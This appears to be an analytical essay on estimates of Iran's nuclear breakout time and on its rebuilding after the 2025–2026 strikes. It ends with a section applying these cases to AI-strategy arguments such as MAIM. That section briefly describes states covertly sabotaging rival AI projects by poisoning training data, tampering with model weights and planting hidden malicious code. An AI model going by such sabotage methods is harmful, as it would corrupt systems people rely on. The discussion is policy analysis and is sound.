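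Albright put more weight on the scientists Israel had killed. He thought their deaths made it much less certain that Iran could build a working bomb. He argued that although bombs can't wipe out knowledge, "know-how certainly can be destroyed". Reuters also acknowledged that Iran's setback might be longer than the intelligence estimates suggest.

Judging by the agencies' own numbers, the delay may have depended on more than the lost centrifuges. According to CSIS, US analysts thought before the strikes that Iran needed one or two weeks to make the material and at least three months to assemble a deliverable weapon. Weaponization therefore took up most of the three to six months, and Iran could enrich uranium at the same time. If it could get the material within one to three months, as CSIS calculated for an intact stock, it would have a bomb about as soon as before the strikes.

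To reach nine months or a year, the agencies must have assumed a slower return to enrichment than that, much more trouble with the metal and other parts, or some of both. Public reporting doesn't reveal which. If they mainly assumed trouble with the metal and other parts, their estimate already includes some of the damage Albright described.

Brewer's argument seems to better explain why the delay is measured in months, since Iran would need years to make that much 60 percent uranium again with few centrifuges. Albright gives a good reason not to treat a year as a firm maximum. A government that doubts whether its first bomb will work may want more time or a test, which estimates of the uranium stock can't account for.

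### Who was estimating, and why

Before the war, Israel and the United States were already measuring the time to different weapons. According to CSIS, Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, thought Iran could build a crude device in 15 days, while the Americans were estimating how long Iran would need to build a weapon it could deliver. The same damage causes a longer delay if the starting point is 15 days, but only by a few months, so the different starting points can't explain why one estimate was six months and another was "many years".

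CSIS suggests two other differences. The Israelis reportedly had agents on the ground, whereas the Americans and the IAEA may have relied more on satellite images and seismic data. The Israelis also seem to have assumed that Iran would abandon the three bombed sites, while the Americans seem to have assumed that it would repair them. All this comes from leaks and public remarks, so it is only a plausible explanation.

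Politics affected which estimates the public heard. American spy chiefs "pushed out new assessments" when President Trump was already insisting that the sites were obliterated, according to The New York Times' *CIA backs Trump's claim of severe damage to Iran's nuclear infrastructure*. The White House released the Israeli statement shortly after Trump told reporters that Israel was preparing a report, according to Israel Hayom (2025). A week later the Pentagon estimated a delay of up to two years, though its own Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had just written "months". This doesn't make the official figures wrong, and whoever leaked the DIA report may have had political motives too.

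By February 2026 the administration had a reason to stress how little time was left. The Washington Times reported that Steve Witkoff, Trump's special envoy, had warned that Iran was about a week from having enough enriched uranium for a bomb. That roughly matches CSIS's estimate of five to ten days for enrichment alone, which assumes that nine cascades are running and the uranium is at hand. Iran had no known working cascades, so Witkoff's figure was misleading about how close Iran was.

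Inspectors could have settled some of these disputes. The IAEA's guidelines call for monthly checks of highly enriched uranium, but the agency has been unable to verify Iran's stock since June 2025, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). By November 2026, it had missed about 17 monthly checks. Iran told the agency that month it would not discuss monitoring while Trump was threatening further attacks. The United States has offered up to $20 million for information about the program, which suggests that its own intelligence has gaps.

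### Which estimates have held up?

The DIA's estimate that the strikes delayed an Iranian weapon by "months" has held up best. The reasoning behind it may have been less accurate, because officials who described the report also said that Iran's centrifuges were largely intact, while Grossi thought it "extremely unlikely" that any had survived at the three main sites.

Ratcliffe's public statement also looks sound, since it was about rebuilding plants, and as of August 2026 Ynet had found no sign that Iran had resumed enrichment. But he made a stronger argument to lawmakers in private. He told them that Iran had lost its only plant for turning uranium into metal and would need years to overcome that, according to the Associated Press' *CIA chief told lawmakers Iran nuclear program set back years*. If the agencies expect Iran to finish a bomb within a year, they must expect it to solve this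 problem in less time than Ratcliffe claimed.

If the later figures are right, the Pentagon's estimate of one to two years is plausible for enrichment but too long for building a weapon. Grossi's estimate of "months" is harder to judge because it was about what Iran could do. More than a year has passed without any known enrichment, but Iran may have chosen not to try.

Israel's estimate of "many years" has held up worst. It could still prove right if Iran can't recover its uranium, or if Iran lost more expertise than the American agencies think. Nothing published since June 2025 shows that either is true, and the reported opening at Isfahan is evidence that Iran can recover the uranium.

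The May 2026 figures seem to be the latest official ones to become public by the end of November. *Israel, Iran, and nuclear weapons*, an October opinion article by Sharon Dolev in The Jerusalem Post, refers to US assessments that show no significant increase in the time to a weapon, but cites no new number. In August, Acton said he imagined that Iran could produce a bomb in less than a year and perhaps "substantially less". Ellie Geranmayeh of the European Council on Foreign Relations would not estimate how long a full rebuild would take.

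None of these estimates covers what an attacker might do with the extra time. Rubio has argued that destroying Iran's air defenses reduced the nuclear threat because Iran would now be less able to protect its sites during a rush to a bomb. A rush that takes nine months would also give Iran's enemies longer to notice and interrupt it than one that takes three. The extra time helps them only if they can find where the work is being done, and a small hidden hall would be much harder to find than Natanz.

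## What has Iran rebuilt since June 2025?

By the end of November 2026, Iran had not visibly repaired any of the enrichment plants that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025, and there was no public evidence that it was enriching uranium. Most of the work visible to satellites went into protecting what had survived, finishing a deep tunnel complex near Natanz, and rebuilding a suspected explosives-testing site that Israel has bombed twice. This case is weaker evidence than the earlier ones of how fast a program can recover, because a second war began eight months after the first ended and Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites throughout.

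### The first five months

Albright and colleagues studied satellite images of the main sites taken up to 20 November 2025, five months after the ceasefire. At Natanz, Iran had filled and capped the hole above the underground halls but had repaired nothing. The pilot plant and the power supply were still in ruins. Around the end of August, workers had spread at least 19 of the site's chillers around the complex, probably so that one attack could not destroy them all. A working plant would need those chillers, so moving them is good evidence that the halls were idle.

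In July, Iran built roads to the bomb holes at Fordow and put up a crane, most likely to assess the damage. It then filled in the holes and took the crane away. The tunnel entrances stayed blocked with soil. At the ruined conversion plant at Isfahan, Iran only cleared some roads and put up fences. Nobody had cleaned up the centrifuge factory at Karaj, and at Kalaye Electric, the centrifuge research site in Tehran, workers had cleared only a narrow path through the rubble.

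The tunnels at Isfahan were busier. Iran probably regained access to the northernmost of the three entrances in late June, then closed it for several weeks to rebuild it. From late July, images often showed vehicles there. By November, Iran had added two barriers up to 4 metres thick, placed so that a cruise missile could not fly straight at the door. The door looked open on 20 November. Albright and colleagues inferred that the tunnels were in use or soon would be, and probably held something very valuable, such as the highly enriched uranium or the new enrichment plant that Iran had declared just before the war.

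Iran instead blocked the entrances to an older pair of tunnels near Natanz, where it may have stored enriched uranium during the war. It filled the lower entrance with soil at the end of August. By November it had blocked both, and workers were still piling cement, soil and rock on top. That would make sense if Iran wanted to lock in something it did not need soon, though the images don't show whether anything was inside.

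Iran did much more clearing at the sites that Israel had linked to weapons research. It demolished buildings at Lavisan 2 in Tehran and removed the rubble, and it was taking down the newer headquarters of SPND, the military research organization, floor by floor. At Shahid Meysami, near Karaj, workers sorted debris into piles and repaved the foundation of one building. Albright and colleagues thought Iran might be salvaging equipment before rebuilding, or removing evidence that inspectors could later find, as it had done at other sites. Some of the work may also have been ordinary demolition, since a gutted office block in a capital city must eventually be torn down. No new laboratory had appeared at any of the three sites.

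Iran was building at two sites that neither Israel nor the United States had bombed in June. At Pickaxe Mountain, the tunnel complex south of Natanz, it finished a security wall around the whole mountain and covered more of the tunnel entrances with rock. At Taleghan 2, inside the Parchin military complex about 30 kilometres from Tehran, it was replacing a building that Israel had bombed in October 2024. Iran had tested explosives there under the Amad Plan, its pre-2003 weapons program. Reconstruction began in mid-May 2025, a month before the June war. The new building was about 40 metres long and contained a cylinder about 36 metres long. Albright and colleagues thought the cylinder could be a vessel for containing explosions, but wrote that there was no current evidence of a nuclear purpose.

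Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, promised in early November to rebuild the country's nuclear facilities with "greater strength". The survey found "minimal progress" toward doing so. Iran would need to import many of the parts, and the United Nations sanctions reimposed that autumn made them harder to get.

### Digging in

During the winter, Iran concentrated on fortifying its nuclear sites. At Taleghan 2, it covered the new building with concrete. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026) reported in January that Iran had reactivated a nearby anti-aircraft site in July 2025, after it had been dormant since at least 2017. At Natanz, an image from 30 January shows a new roof over a building that the strikes had destroyed. The roof blocks the view from satellites, so it is unclear whether Iran was repairing the building or searching the rubble.

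Granados and Breeden's (2026) study of satellite images for the New York Times found that Iran had repaired several missile bases quickly but had made only limited fixes at its main nuclear sites. Joseph Rodgers of CSIS told them that until recently most of the activity at the nuclear sites had been damage assessment and stabilization, such as clearing debris and filling craters. "We haven't seen any intensive recovery efforts to try to get equipment out," he said. *This is Beirut* (2026) reported the newspaper's suggestion that Iran's immediate priority was a working missile force. The missile base repairs show that Iran could still carry out large repairs when it wanted to, at least at sites that did not depend on centrifuges and sanctioned parts.

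Iran had buried all three entrances to the Isfahan tunnels by mid-February 2026, according to *Satellite images Show Iran Repairing and Fortifying Sites Amid US Tensions* (Delrue, 2026). It had filled the same entrances with soil in June 2025, shortly before American missiles hit them, so by February it was probably expecting another attack. The tunnels were also less likely to hold a working enrichment plant once the entrances were buried, because staff and supplies could no longer get in that way. But vehicles could apparently use the northern entrance for at least four months in 2025. Iran could have moved uranium or equipment in or out during that time, although the IAEA did not think the uranium had left.

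### The second war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. President Trump said one of the main aims was to keep Iran from building a nuclear weapon (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *A primer on uranium enrichment as Iran's nuclear program faces scrutiny*). The first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and hit command centers, air defenses, missile and drone launch sites, and airfields.

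The attackers bombed nuclear sites again but did little new damage to the enrichment plants. They focused on places that Israel linked to building the weapon itself. On 3 March Israel bombed Min Zadai, a partly underground complex on the north-eastern edge of Tehran. The Jerusalem Post (2026) reported an Israeli military spokesman as saying that intelligence officers had found it by following nuclear scientists who were trying to travel there in secret. Israel called the complex a nuclear headquarters where scientists were developing key weapon components. Le Monde suggested that they were working on the metal for weapon cores.

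If Israel was right about Min Zadai, Iran had resumed some weapons work within eight months of the June 2025 strikes, which would be the most important evidence of recovery in this period. But Israel was justifying a war when it made the claim, and no inspector has seen the site. Satellite images can confirm that a complex there was bombed, but not what the scientists were doing inside.

Israel also bombed Taleghan 2 that month, weeks after Iran had covered it with concrete. It hit Malek Ashtar University in Tehran, a laboratory-type building next to the ruins of Lavisan 2, and Imam Hussein University, which belongs to the Revolutionary Guards. The Jerusalem Post (2026) describes the research at Imam Hussein as related to ballistic missiles, so that strike may have had little to do with a nuclear weapon.

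In May, Albright's institute published its assessment of the damage. *US, Israel Cripple Iran's Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows* (Vilches Arguello, 2026) relays a count of at least six confirmed nuclear-related sites destroyed and between nine and twelve hit in total. The Jerusalem Post's summary of the same research gives lower numbers, with at least four sites that Israel had tied to nuclear weapons and three more with a likely connection. All these totals depend partly on Israel's descriptions of what the buildings were for, which matters more than the difference between them.

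The institute concluded that Iran would now have only a low chance of finishing a nuclear weapon, even with one or two years to try. It said that before June 2025 Iran could probably have built one in under six months. It attributed the change to the destroyed facilities, the lost equipment and the deaths of people who knew how to do the final steps. Albright had already argued in December 2025 that Iran's surviving weapons scientists would have less expertise to draw on and would face more personal danger (Institute for Science and International Security transcript, 2025).

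US intelligence agencies disagreed. Reuters reported that same month that they thought the new war had not changed the time Iran would need to build a bomb. Different methods could explain part of the gap, since an estimate of how long a project will take often assumes that the work goes to plan, whereas the institute also considered how likely the work was to fail. But this can't explain all of it, because if Iran has little chance of success within two years, an estimate of up to a year is badly wrong.

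The institute has stronger evidence about the condition of the buildings than about how many scientists and machines were inside. That number matters more here, because a small team could do much of the non-nuclear work in another building. The agencies may know more about the scientists and machines, but they have not published their reasoning. The institute's warning about technical failure is still worth taking seriously, because Iran has never built a nuclear weapon and the people most likely to spot a mistake may be dead.

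### After the April truce

A truce in April 2026 gave Iran another chance to repair its sites. That summer it signed a memorandum of understanding with the United States, but the two governments gave different accounts of whether Iran had agreed to let inspectors into its most sensitive sites, according to the Stimson Center's *Nuclear Security News and Member Updates Roundup, May and June 2026* (2026). On 21 July Trump threatened to bomb Pickaxe Mountain. Fighting resumed, and Iran fired drones and missiles at American bases in three Middle Eastern countries on 3 and 4 September. By late November there had been relatively little fighting for some time, but there was still no peace deal.

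Images published in July showed repairs at Parchin and Pickaxe Mountain but none at Natanz, Fordow or Isfahan, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran attempting to restore nuclear sites damaged in war*. Sources told the newspaper in September that Iran was not running any centrifuges to enrich uranium and could not yet easily reach its uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent.

Iran resumed work on Taleghan 2 within about three months of the March strike. In June it repaired the holes from Israel's bombs and put concrete caps over them. By 13 September it had stretched a tarpaulin over the buried part of the building, and an image from that day shows concrete mixers, cranes, bulldozers and dump trucks around it. Workers had also built a concrete apron along one side for extra blast protection. The Times of Israel's *Satellite images show Iran rapidly working to rebuild nuclear site* quotes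 the institute as asking "why Iran keeps rebuilding it".

Taleghan 2 is the clearest example of physical recovery since June 2025. Iran took about eight months to turn a construction site into a concrete-covered building, lost it about two months later, and soon started rebuilding. But a building is much easier to replace than the equipment inside it. Iran can pour concrete with its own materials, and the images don't show whether it also had to replace a test vessel or diagnostic equipment. The Jerusalem Post's sources thought Iran had made no real progress in restoring the facilities it needs to build a weapon, and they could be right even though Iran is rebuilding Taleghan 2.

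Construction at Pickaxe Mountain has also increased. *Update on Iran's Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, October 2025) found that Iran was neither expanding the site nor speeding up its work there. Eleven months later, *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (Bermudez, 2026) reported more construction in 2026 than at any other time in the site's history.

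Bermudez and colleagues at CSIS compared six years of radar and optical images to find where the ground had changed, and examined detailed pictures from 9 July and 9 August 2026. According to Financial News (2026), they saw Iran raising and reinforcing the tunnel entrances, paving roads inside the complex, and levelling and removing excavated soil. This work would be equally useful for an enrichment plant, the centrifuge assembly center that Iran says it is building, or any other tunnel expected to be bombed.

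### What the images can't settle

Outsiders often report a suspicion about a site together with the image that prompted it. The two have very different standing.

| Site | What images show | What outsiders suspect | Why it is uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz and Fordow | no visible repairs to the plants | no enrichment | nobody can see into the halls |
| Isfahan tunnels | entrances reopened in 2025 and buried by February 2026 | stored uranium, perhaps an enrichment plant | inspectors have never seen the plant |
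| Pickaxe Mountain | thicker entrances, new roads, a wall | an enrichment plant, or stored uranium and centrifuges | Iran declared a different use |
| Taleghan 2 | a bunker rebuilt after each attack | explosives tests for a weapon | the tests could be conventional |
| Behjatabad | new tunnels and a wall | a missile base or a nuclear site | construction is unfinished |

The boldest claims are about Pickaxe Mountain. Linn (2026) reports an Israeli intelligence assessment that Iran has moved enriched uranium there, and Ynetnews (2026) cites reports that Israel believes the Revolutionary Guards have moved thousands of centrifuges there. If both are true, Iran has gathered the main things it needs for a new enrichment plant at a site that even the largest American conventional bombs might not destroy.

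Neither claim comes with public evidence, and both fit poorly with other accounts. In March 2026 the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said the agency believed that a significant amount of the most highly enriched uranium was in the Isfahan tunnels. The Jerusalem Post's sources worried that Iran would reconnect surviving centrifuges, but only a few hundred of them. Both accounts could be true even if Iran had moved some of the material. But the claims appeared while Trump was threatening to bomb the mountain, and officials who favored a strike had a reason to make the threat from the site sound urgent.

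Even the amount of recent activity at Pickaxe Mountain is in dispute. On 26 November Trump said the United States had not seen "any real activity" there lately, though he promised to hit the site if he ordered new attacks. The latest detailed image in the CSIS study was more than three months old by then, so work may have slowed since. Trump may also have meant nuclear activity rather than construction. Iran says no nuclear work is taking place at the site.

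The newest site is near Behjatabad, about 62 kilometres from both Pickaxe Mountain and the Isfahan complex. *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat* (Cook, 2026) uses satellite images to describe its growth. Visible construction started in December 2025. A road to the tunnel area appeared by January, one tunnel was taking shape by April, and another followed about two months later. On 24 November 2026 the site had at least four active tunnel entrances, several checkpoints and what looked like a place to store explosives. It will cover about 49 square kilometres.

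Albright's institute said that a nuclear purpose "cannot be ruled out", but the same is true of almost any large tunnel in Iran. Sam Lair of the Foreign Policy Research Institute thought the site could be a new missile base for the Revolutionary Guards because its entrances and location resemble those of other bases. A missile base seems the better guess for now, since Iran has many underground ones and put missile repairs first after the June 2025 war. The site is halfway between two nuclear complexes, which may point to a nuclear purpose but could be a coincidence. Work continued there throughout the second war, so Iran can still excavate a large new site while under attack.

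### Without inspectors

Until June 2025 the IAEA had access to all of Iran's declared nuclear sites, including the enrichment plants. In September 2026 Grossi told the agency's board that Iran had provided neither information about its declared nuclear material and facilities nor access to check them. According to the Associated Press, inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power reactor since June 2025, where they carried out an inspection on 12–15 September 2026. Bushehr runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5 percent and is an unlikely site for a weapons program.

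The IAEA's report of 13 November 2026 singled out the Isfahan enrichment plant, which the agency still could not locate seventeen months after Iran declared it. According to Reuters, the report said the agency was "increasingly concerned" that Iran had not let it inspect the plant or see the design plans. The plant may be an empty hall, a wreck or a place where Iran could install centrifuges fairly quickly. Inspectors could probably find out which in a single visit, if Iran showed them where the plant is.

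Iran says it is committed to resuming full safeguards once legal and practical conditions allow, but not until "the root causes of the present situation" are addressed. In a letter to the IAEA, it objected to the American reward for information about its program and asked for assurances that nobody would disclose or misuse what the agency learned. Iran has some reason to worry that details of its surviving sites could help someone choose targets. But keeping inspectors out would also help Iran hide stolen uranium or a secret plant, so outsiders can't tell its motive from the refusal.

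In September 2025 Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said that satellite images could not establish what Iran was building at Pickaxe Mountain and called for IAEA inspectors to verify it on the ground. But CSIS pointed out that Iran was barring those inspectors.

The gap also makes a diplomatic settlement harder. In October 2026 the US vice president, JD Vance, said Iran would have to make a "meaningful" reduction in its enrichment capacity to end the war. But *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026) makes clear that nobody outside Iran knows what capacity it has left. To verify a reduction, inspectors would first have to find and count the surviving centrifuges, including any that Iran made after inspectors lost access to its workshops in 2021. They would also have to account for all the enriched uranium, some of which may be under collapsed rock. On 19 November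 the United States, Britain, France and Germany demanded that Iran restore access, according to *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (Israel National News, 2026).

### A poor test of recovery

Iran restored enrichment at Natanz within five months of the 2021 sabotage. By late November 2026, seventeen months after the June 2025 strikes, it had not resumed any known enrichment. The strikes did far more damage than the sabotage, but several other things also changed, so the longer halt doesn't by itself show that bombing works much better than sabotage.

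Iran had only eight months before the second war, and probably spent part of that time expecting it. Since the April truce, it has faced repeated threats against the site where it would be most likely to rebuild. Even if Iran has the parts and engineers to repair Natanz or Fordow, it has good reason not to, because an attacker who has already hit them could hit them again. The lack of repairs therefore doesn't show how long repairs would take.

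Iran's actions fit this explanation. It scattered the chillers, buried tunnel entrances and worked on its deepest site. But the evidence would look much the same if Iran had lost most of its centrifuges and could not make more, since it would then have nothing to put in a repaired hall. Both explanations could be true, and images of an untouched ruin can't show whether Iran is waiting to rebuild or unable to.

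The second war also interrupted any recovery in weapons work. If Israel was right about Min Zadai, we cannot know how far the scientists there would have got by the end of 2026. Iran may also have rebuilt in places that outsiders have not found. After Stuxnet and the 2021 attack, analysts could follow the repairs because inspectors counted the cascades. They could not do that now, and a secret hall with a thousand centrifuges could fit inside an ordinary industrial building. The lack of any known enrichment is decent evidence against a large plant, which would need a lot of power and many workers, but much weaker evidence against a small one.

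This may not matter much to someone deciding whether to bomb a program. If an attacker is willing to keep watching and striking for years, the important question is how much the target can rebuild under those conditions, and so far Iran has visibly rebuilt little. That policy has also led to a second war, missile attacks on American bases across the region and the loss of inspections. Events since June 2025 are some evidence of the whole policy's effect, but very little evidence of what one twelve-day campaign would have achieved if the attackers had then stopped.

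### Does Iran now want a bomb?

When the strikes began in June 2025, the IAEA had no credible indication that Iran had a coordinated weapons program. Since then, the evidence about Iran's intentions has become more worrying and harder to check.

The main change is in who makes the decisions. James Acton thought Khamenei wanted the option of a bomb but had not decided to build one, and Khamenei is now dead. The Institute for the Study of War judged in *Iran Update, September 4, 2026* (2026) that a hardline faction of the Revolutionary Guards appeared to be in control. It described the faction as dissatisfied with the state of the war and willing to use force to change it. Such leaders may also be more willing to risk building a bomb. But the institute said their key objective was recognized control over the Strait of Hormuz, the shipping route out of the Persian Gulf, and they may see the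 strait as a better source of leverage than a weapon they don't yet have.

The case for a bomb has also become easier to make inside Iran. The country spent years close to a weapon without building one, and its enemies still attacked it twice in nine months. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) suggested in September that Iran's case for weaponization might be growing as the war went on. An Iranian official who had argued before June 2025 that restraint would prevent an attack would now find that argument very hard to defend.

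There is also a practical argument against building a bomb. Israel says it found Min Zadai by following the scientists. Even if some details of that story are wrong, anyone in Tehran considering a secret bomb project has to assume that Israel might find the next site the same way and bomb it before the weapon is ready. Trying to build a bomb could therefore provoke the attack that the bomb was supposed to deter. This argument is weaker if Iran thinks Israel and the United States will attack whether or not it builds one.

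Iran's physical activity is mixed evidence of a weapons effort. Its repeated work on Taleghan 2 strongly suggests that the site matters a great deal to someone in the military, though possibly for conventional explosives. The reported work at Min Zadai would be stronger evidence if independent sources could confirm it. But if Iran's government had ordered a bomb as fast as possible, it would presumably have made recovering its uranium enriched to 60 percent the top priority. Outsiders had seen no intensive attempt to do that by February 2026, and in July they saw no restoration work at the three main sites.

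Iran could be trying to recover the uranium secretly. Sources told The Jerusalem Post that it might dig toward the material from a distance, which could take months or even years. They also said a tenth of the stock might eventually be enough for one bomb. That is about 44 kilograms, slightly more than the roughly 40 that Albright and colleagues thought one weapon would require. Iran has been digging in many places, often well away from the bombed buildings, and putting up structures that block the view from above.

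On balance, the evidence suggests that Iran is preserving its ability to build a bomb, but it is not strong enough to show that Iran has decided to build one. In June 2026 Albright rejected the idea that the war had left Iran stronger and said that "the centrifuge program as it was no longer exists", according to Iran International's *Top nuclear expert rejects claim Iran emerged stronger from war* (2026). He was talking about capacity and may well be right, but Iran could have fewer centrifuges and experts and still want a bomb more than before.

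## How do arguments about attacking AI programs use these cases?

Since 2025, writers on AI strategy have argued about whether states will sabotage or bomb one another's AI projects. They draw much more on Cold War deterrence theory than on past attacks on nuclear programs. The best-known proposal, MAIM, cites Stuxnet but doesn't estimate how long a damaged AI project would take to recover.

### The argument for MAIM

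MAIM comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Superintelligence here means AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A state that built superintelligence and controlled it could dominate every other state. A state that built it and lost control would endanger everyone. Rivals have reason to fear both.
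2. Rivals will therefore try to disable such a project before it nears completion.
3. They have the means. They can spy on the project, secretly spoil its work, openly hack its cooling systems or power supply, bomb its data centers, or threaten something unrelated to AI.
4. The target can't protect itself at an acceptable cost. Data centers above ground have no defense against hypersonic missiles, and building them underground could take three to five times as long.
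5. Once every state understands this, none makes an all-out bid, and the resulting standoff postpones superintelligence.

Hendrycks and his co-authors consider strikes on data centers possible but "likely unnecessary". They want states to get better at cyberattacks so that bombing can be avoided, and to agree not to fortify their data centers. They don't expect the standoff to last for decades. They think states that want the benefits of more capable AI will have a reason to accept inspections.

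Whether the standoff holds depends on how quickly a damaged project recovers. Suppose one state is six months ahead of its rival, the rival keeps working, and nobody retaliates. If an attack delays the leader by two months, the leader is still four months ahead and may well keep racing. If the attack delays it by a year, the leader falls six months behind. The threat of a year's delay could deter a government, but the threat of a two-month delay might only persuade it to buy spare equipment.

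### Sabotage on the model of Stuxnet

Hendrycks and colleagues liken covert sabotage of an AI project to Stuxnet. Insiders could tamper with the training data or with the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Hackers could quietly degrade the training so that the finished model performs poorly. Training results are hard to predict even without interference, so the developers might blame bad luck. The comparison is apt on this point because Iran's IR-1 centrifuges also failed often enough on their own to hide the malware's effects.

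Stuxnet is much weaker evidence that sabotage can disable a program. Iran kept up its output of enriched uranium and replaced the broken machines within months. Jon Lindsay argued that the attackers limited the damage because they feared getting caught. Saboteurs of an AI project would face the same trade-off, because making a model slightly worse than expected won't stop the project, while making it fail completely will prompt an investigation.

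An attack also can't persuade a government to stop if the government doesn't know about it, and Iran's leaders may not have known about Stuxnet for most of the time it was breaking their centrifuges. Hendrycks and colleagues partly answer this by proposing that every state's readiness to sabotage be common knowledge, even if particular operations stay secret. But by late 2010 Iran knew that someone could get malware into Natanz, and it kept expanding its program.

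Iran's later history also makes it harder to believe that bombing will be unnecessary. More sabotage followed Stuxnet in 2020 and 2021, and then an air campaign in June 2025. This single case spans more than fifteen years and several changes of government, so it doesn't prove that sabotage leads to bombing. But it fits the escalation Hendrycks and colleagues describe, in which leaders consider strikes after subtler methods have failed.

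### Can the target simply rebuild?

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that states will behave as MAIM predicts. They argue that nuclear deterrence works because a nuclear attack is unmistakable, the victim knows who launched it, and retaliation is very likely to succeed. Attacks on AI projects offer much less certainty. The target could rebuild its data centers or move training elsewhere, and might eventually spread the work over many sites or put it underground. The attacker would also risk war with a nuclear power, so its threats might not be believable.

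They name no attack on a nuclear program and give no rebuilding time. The nuclear cases support their point about moving the work, since Iran had moved its centrifuge-parts machines from Karaj to Natanz within ten months of the 2021 attack. The evidence on rebuilding is mixed. Iran replaced its centrifuges quickly after Stuxnet, but Iraq never replaced Osirak, and seventeen months after the June 2025 strikes Iran had not visibly repaired any of its bombed enrichment plants. A target's ability to rebuild eventually also matters little to an attacker if the race will be over in a year.

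Wildeford and Delaney also think AI lacks a clear red line. A state could move toward superintelligence in small steps, none of which would obviously justify an attack. In a footnote, they contrast this with nuclear weapons. They call building one a "quite clear and visible" line for states that have no recognized right to them.

The nuclear cases don't support that contrast. In 1983 the CIA saw no identifiable weapons program in Iraq, although a secret one already existed. In 2025 US intelligence assessed publicly that Iran was not building a weapon, and the United States bombed it anyway. Vague red lines evidently don't prevent attacks, but they make deterrence less useful, because a government that can't tell which step will get it bombed has less reason to stop short of it.

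A reply posted under the article, apparently by one of the MAIM paper's authors, proposes a clearer line, which is a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. The writer expects such an effort to take months and thinks rivals could detect and disrupt it. Even a short delay could be valuable then, because it would come when the leader was pulling away fastest. The leader could restart the effort after repairs, though, so the attacker would have to keep watching and be ready to strike again.

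### How much delay is enough?

Oscar Delaney, who works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, later reviewed the debate and put numbers on it. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, assumes that the United States leads and China attacks, and breaks the argument into three claims:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 percent likely).
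- If so, China will attack, and will delay American AI development by at least six months (about 60 percent).
- If so, the United States will back down to avoid a world war (about 60 percent).

Multiplying these probabilities gives the 25 percent chance that Delaney reports for MAIM as a whole. Multiplying only the first two gives 42 percent. So Delaney's figures imply a roughly 17 percent chance that China delays the United States by six months and the United States keeps racing anyway.

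The review does not use any attack on a nuclear program as evidence, and its six-month figure is a threshold for a successful attack, not a forecast. But the figure is one of the few in this debate that can be tested against the nuclear cases, though the result depends on what the six months measure.

| Attack | Recovery of what the attackers hit | Delay to a bomb or its material |
|---|---|---|
| Osirak, 1981 | Iraq never replaced the reactor | unknown, and may have been negative |
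| Stuxnet, 2009–10 | 17–20 months for working centrifuges | perhaps a few weeks |
| Natanz power attack, 2021 | under five months for working cascades | about two and a half weeks |
| Iran, June 2025 | no known enrichment after 17 months | about six months |

Damaged facilities took at least six months to recover after three of the four attacks, but only the June 2025 campaign clearly delayed a bomb by that long, and only just. Delaney's six-month test is about American AI development as a whole, so the delay to a bomb is the closer comparison. A data center could be out of use for two years but delay the next model by much less if the developers could train it elsewhere.

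These cases therefore give little support to the idea that one attack would delay a program for long enough. The best support is Kenneth Pollack's defense of the Osirak raid, which is that a delay only has to last until something else stops the program. In Iraq that was the 1991 Gulf War, which Israel could not have counted on. Hendrycks and colleagues do at least propose using the time to work out inspections that let both sides proceed safely. The 2015 nuclear deal is somewhat encouraging for that plan, because it added most of a year to Iran's breakout time, far more than Stuxnet or the 2021 attack seems to have added.

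If one attack isn't enough, the attacker has to repeat it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a 2025 paper by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes among its questions whether repeated sabotage is viable. If each attack delays the target by six months, preventing progress for five years takes ten successful attacks, and the target can learn from each one.

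Of these countries, only Iran has faced anything like this. The repeated sabotage of 2020 and 2021 did not hold its program back for long. The bombing and threats since June 2025 seem to have worked better, because Iran is not known to have resumed enrichment. But they have involved two wars and the loss of inspections. It is hard to imagine the United States or China bombing the other every year or so and accepting similar consequences.

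Delaney's 60 percent estimate for backing down is harder to check. Iraq continued its program after the 1981 strike, and Iran continued after both rounds of sabotage. Syria apparently gave up, but it had depended on foreign help, and Iraq stopped after 1991 with inspectors in its factories. Neither reason for stopping would apply to the United States. But Delaney's estimate rests on fear of nuclear war, and these cases provide no evidence about that because none of the targets had nuclear weapons.

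Delaney also suggests that China could plant hidden malicious code in American models, or claim to have done so, and leave the United States unable to trust them for military work. Stuxnet offers modest support for this idea, because doubt about whether the malware was gone may have reduced Iran's output somewhat, though it did not change Iran's course.

### Recovery as a form of deterrence

Karl Mueller's chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection, describes three kinds of policy for a state that fears an attack. The state can make attacks less likely to succeed, threaten to punish them, or make peace more attractive to its rival. Mueller includes spare capacity and a "capacity for reconstitution" in the first group. A rival that expects the target to recover quickly has less reason to attack.

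Mueller sees a limit to this. If a rival has almost nothing to lose by attacking, it might as well try, however poor the odds. He also suspects that attacks small enough to deny may have small effects, a description that fits Stuxnet. He cites no particular nuclear case, but he notes that most of the methods a state might use against AI have been used or considered against nuclear weapons programs.

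Iran's experience is evidence against the idea that fast recovery deters attackers. Iran recovered quickly from both Stuxnet and the sabotage of 2021, but its enemies attacked again each time, eventually with bombs. Its ability to recover may have convinced them that they needed heavier weapons. Having more than one site may have deterred some attacks, but nobody knows how many attacks governments decided against.

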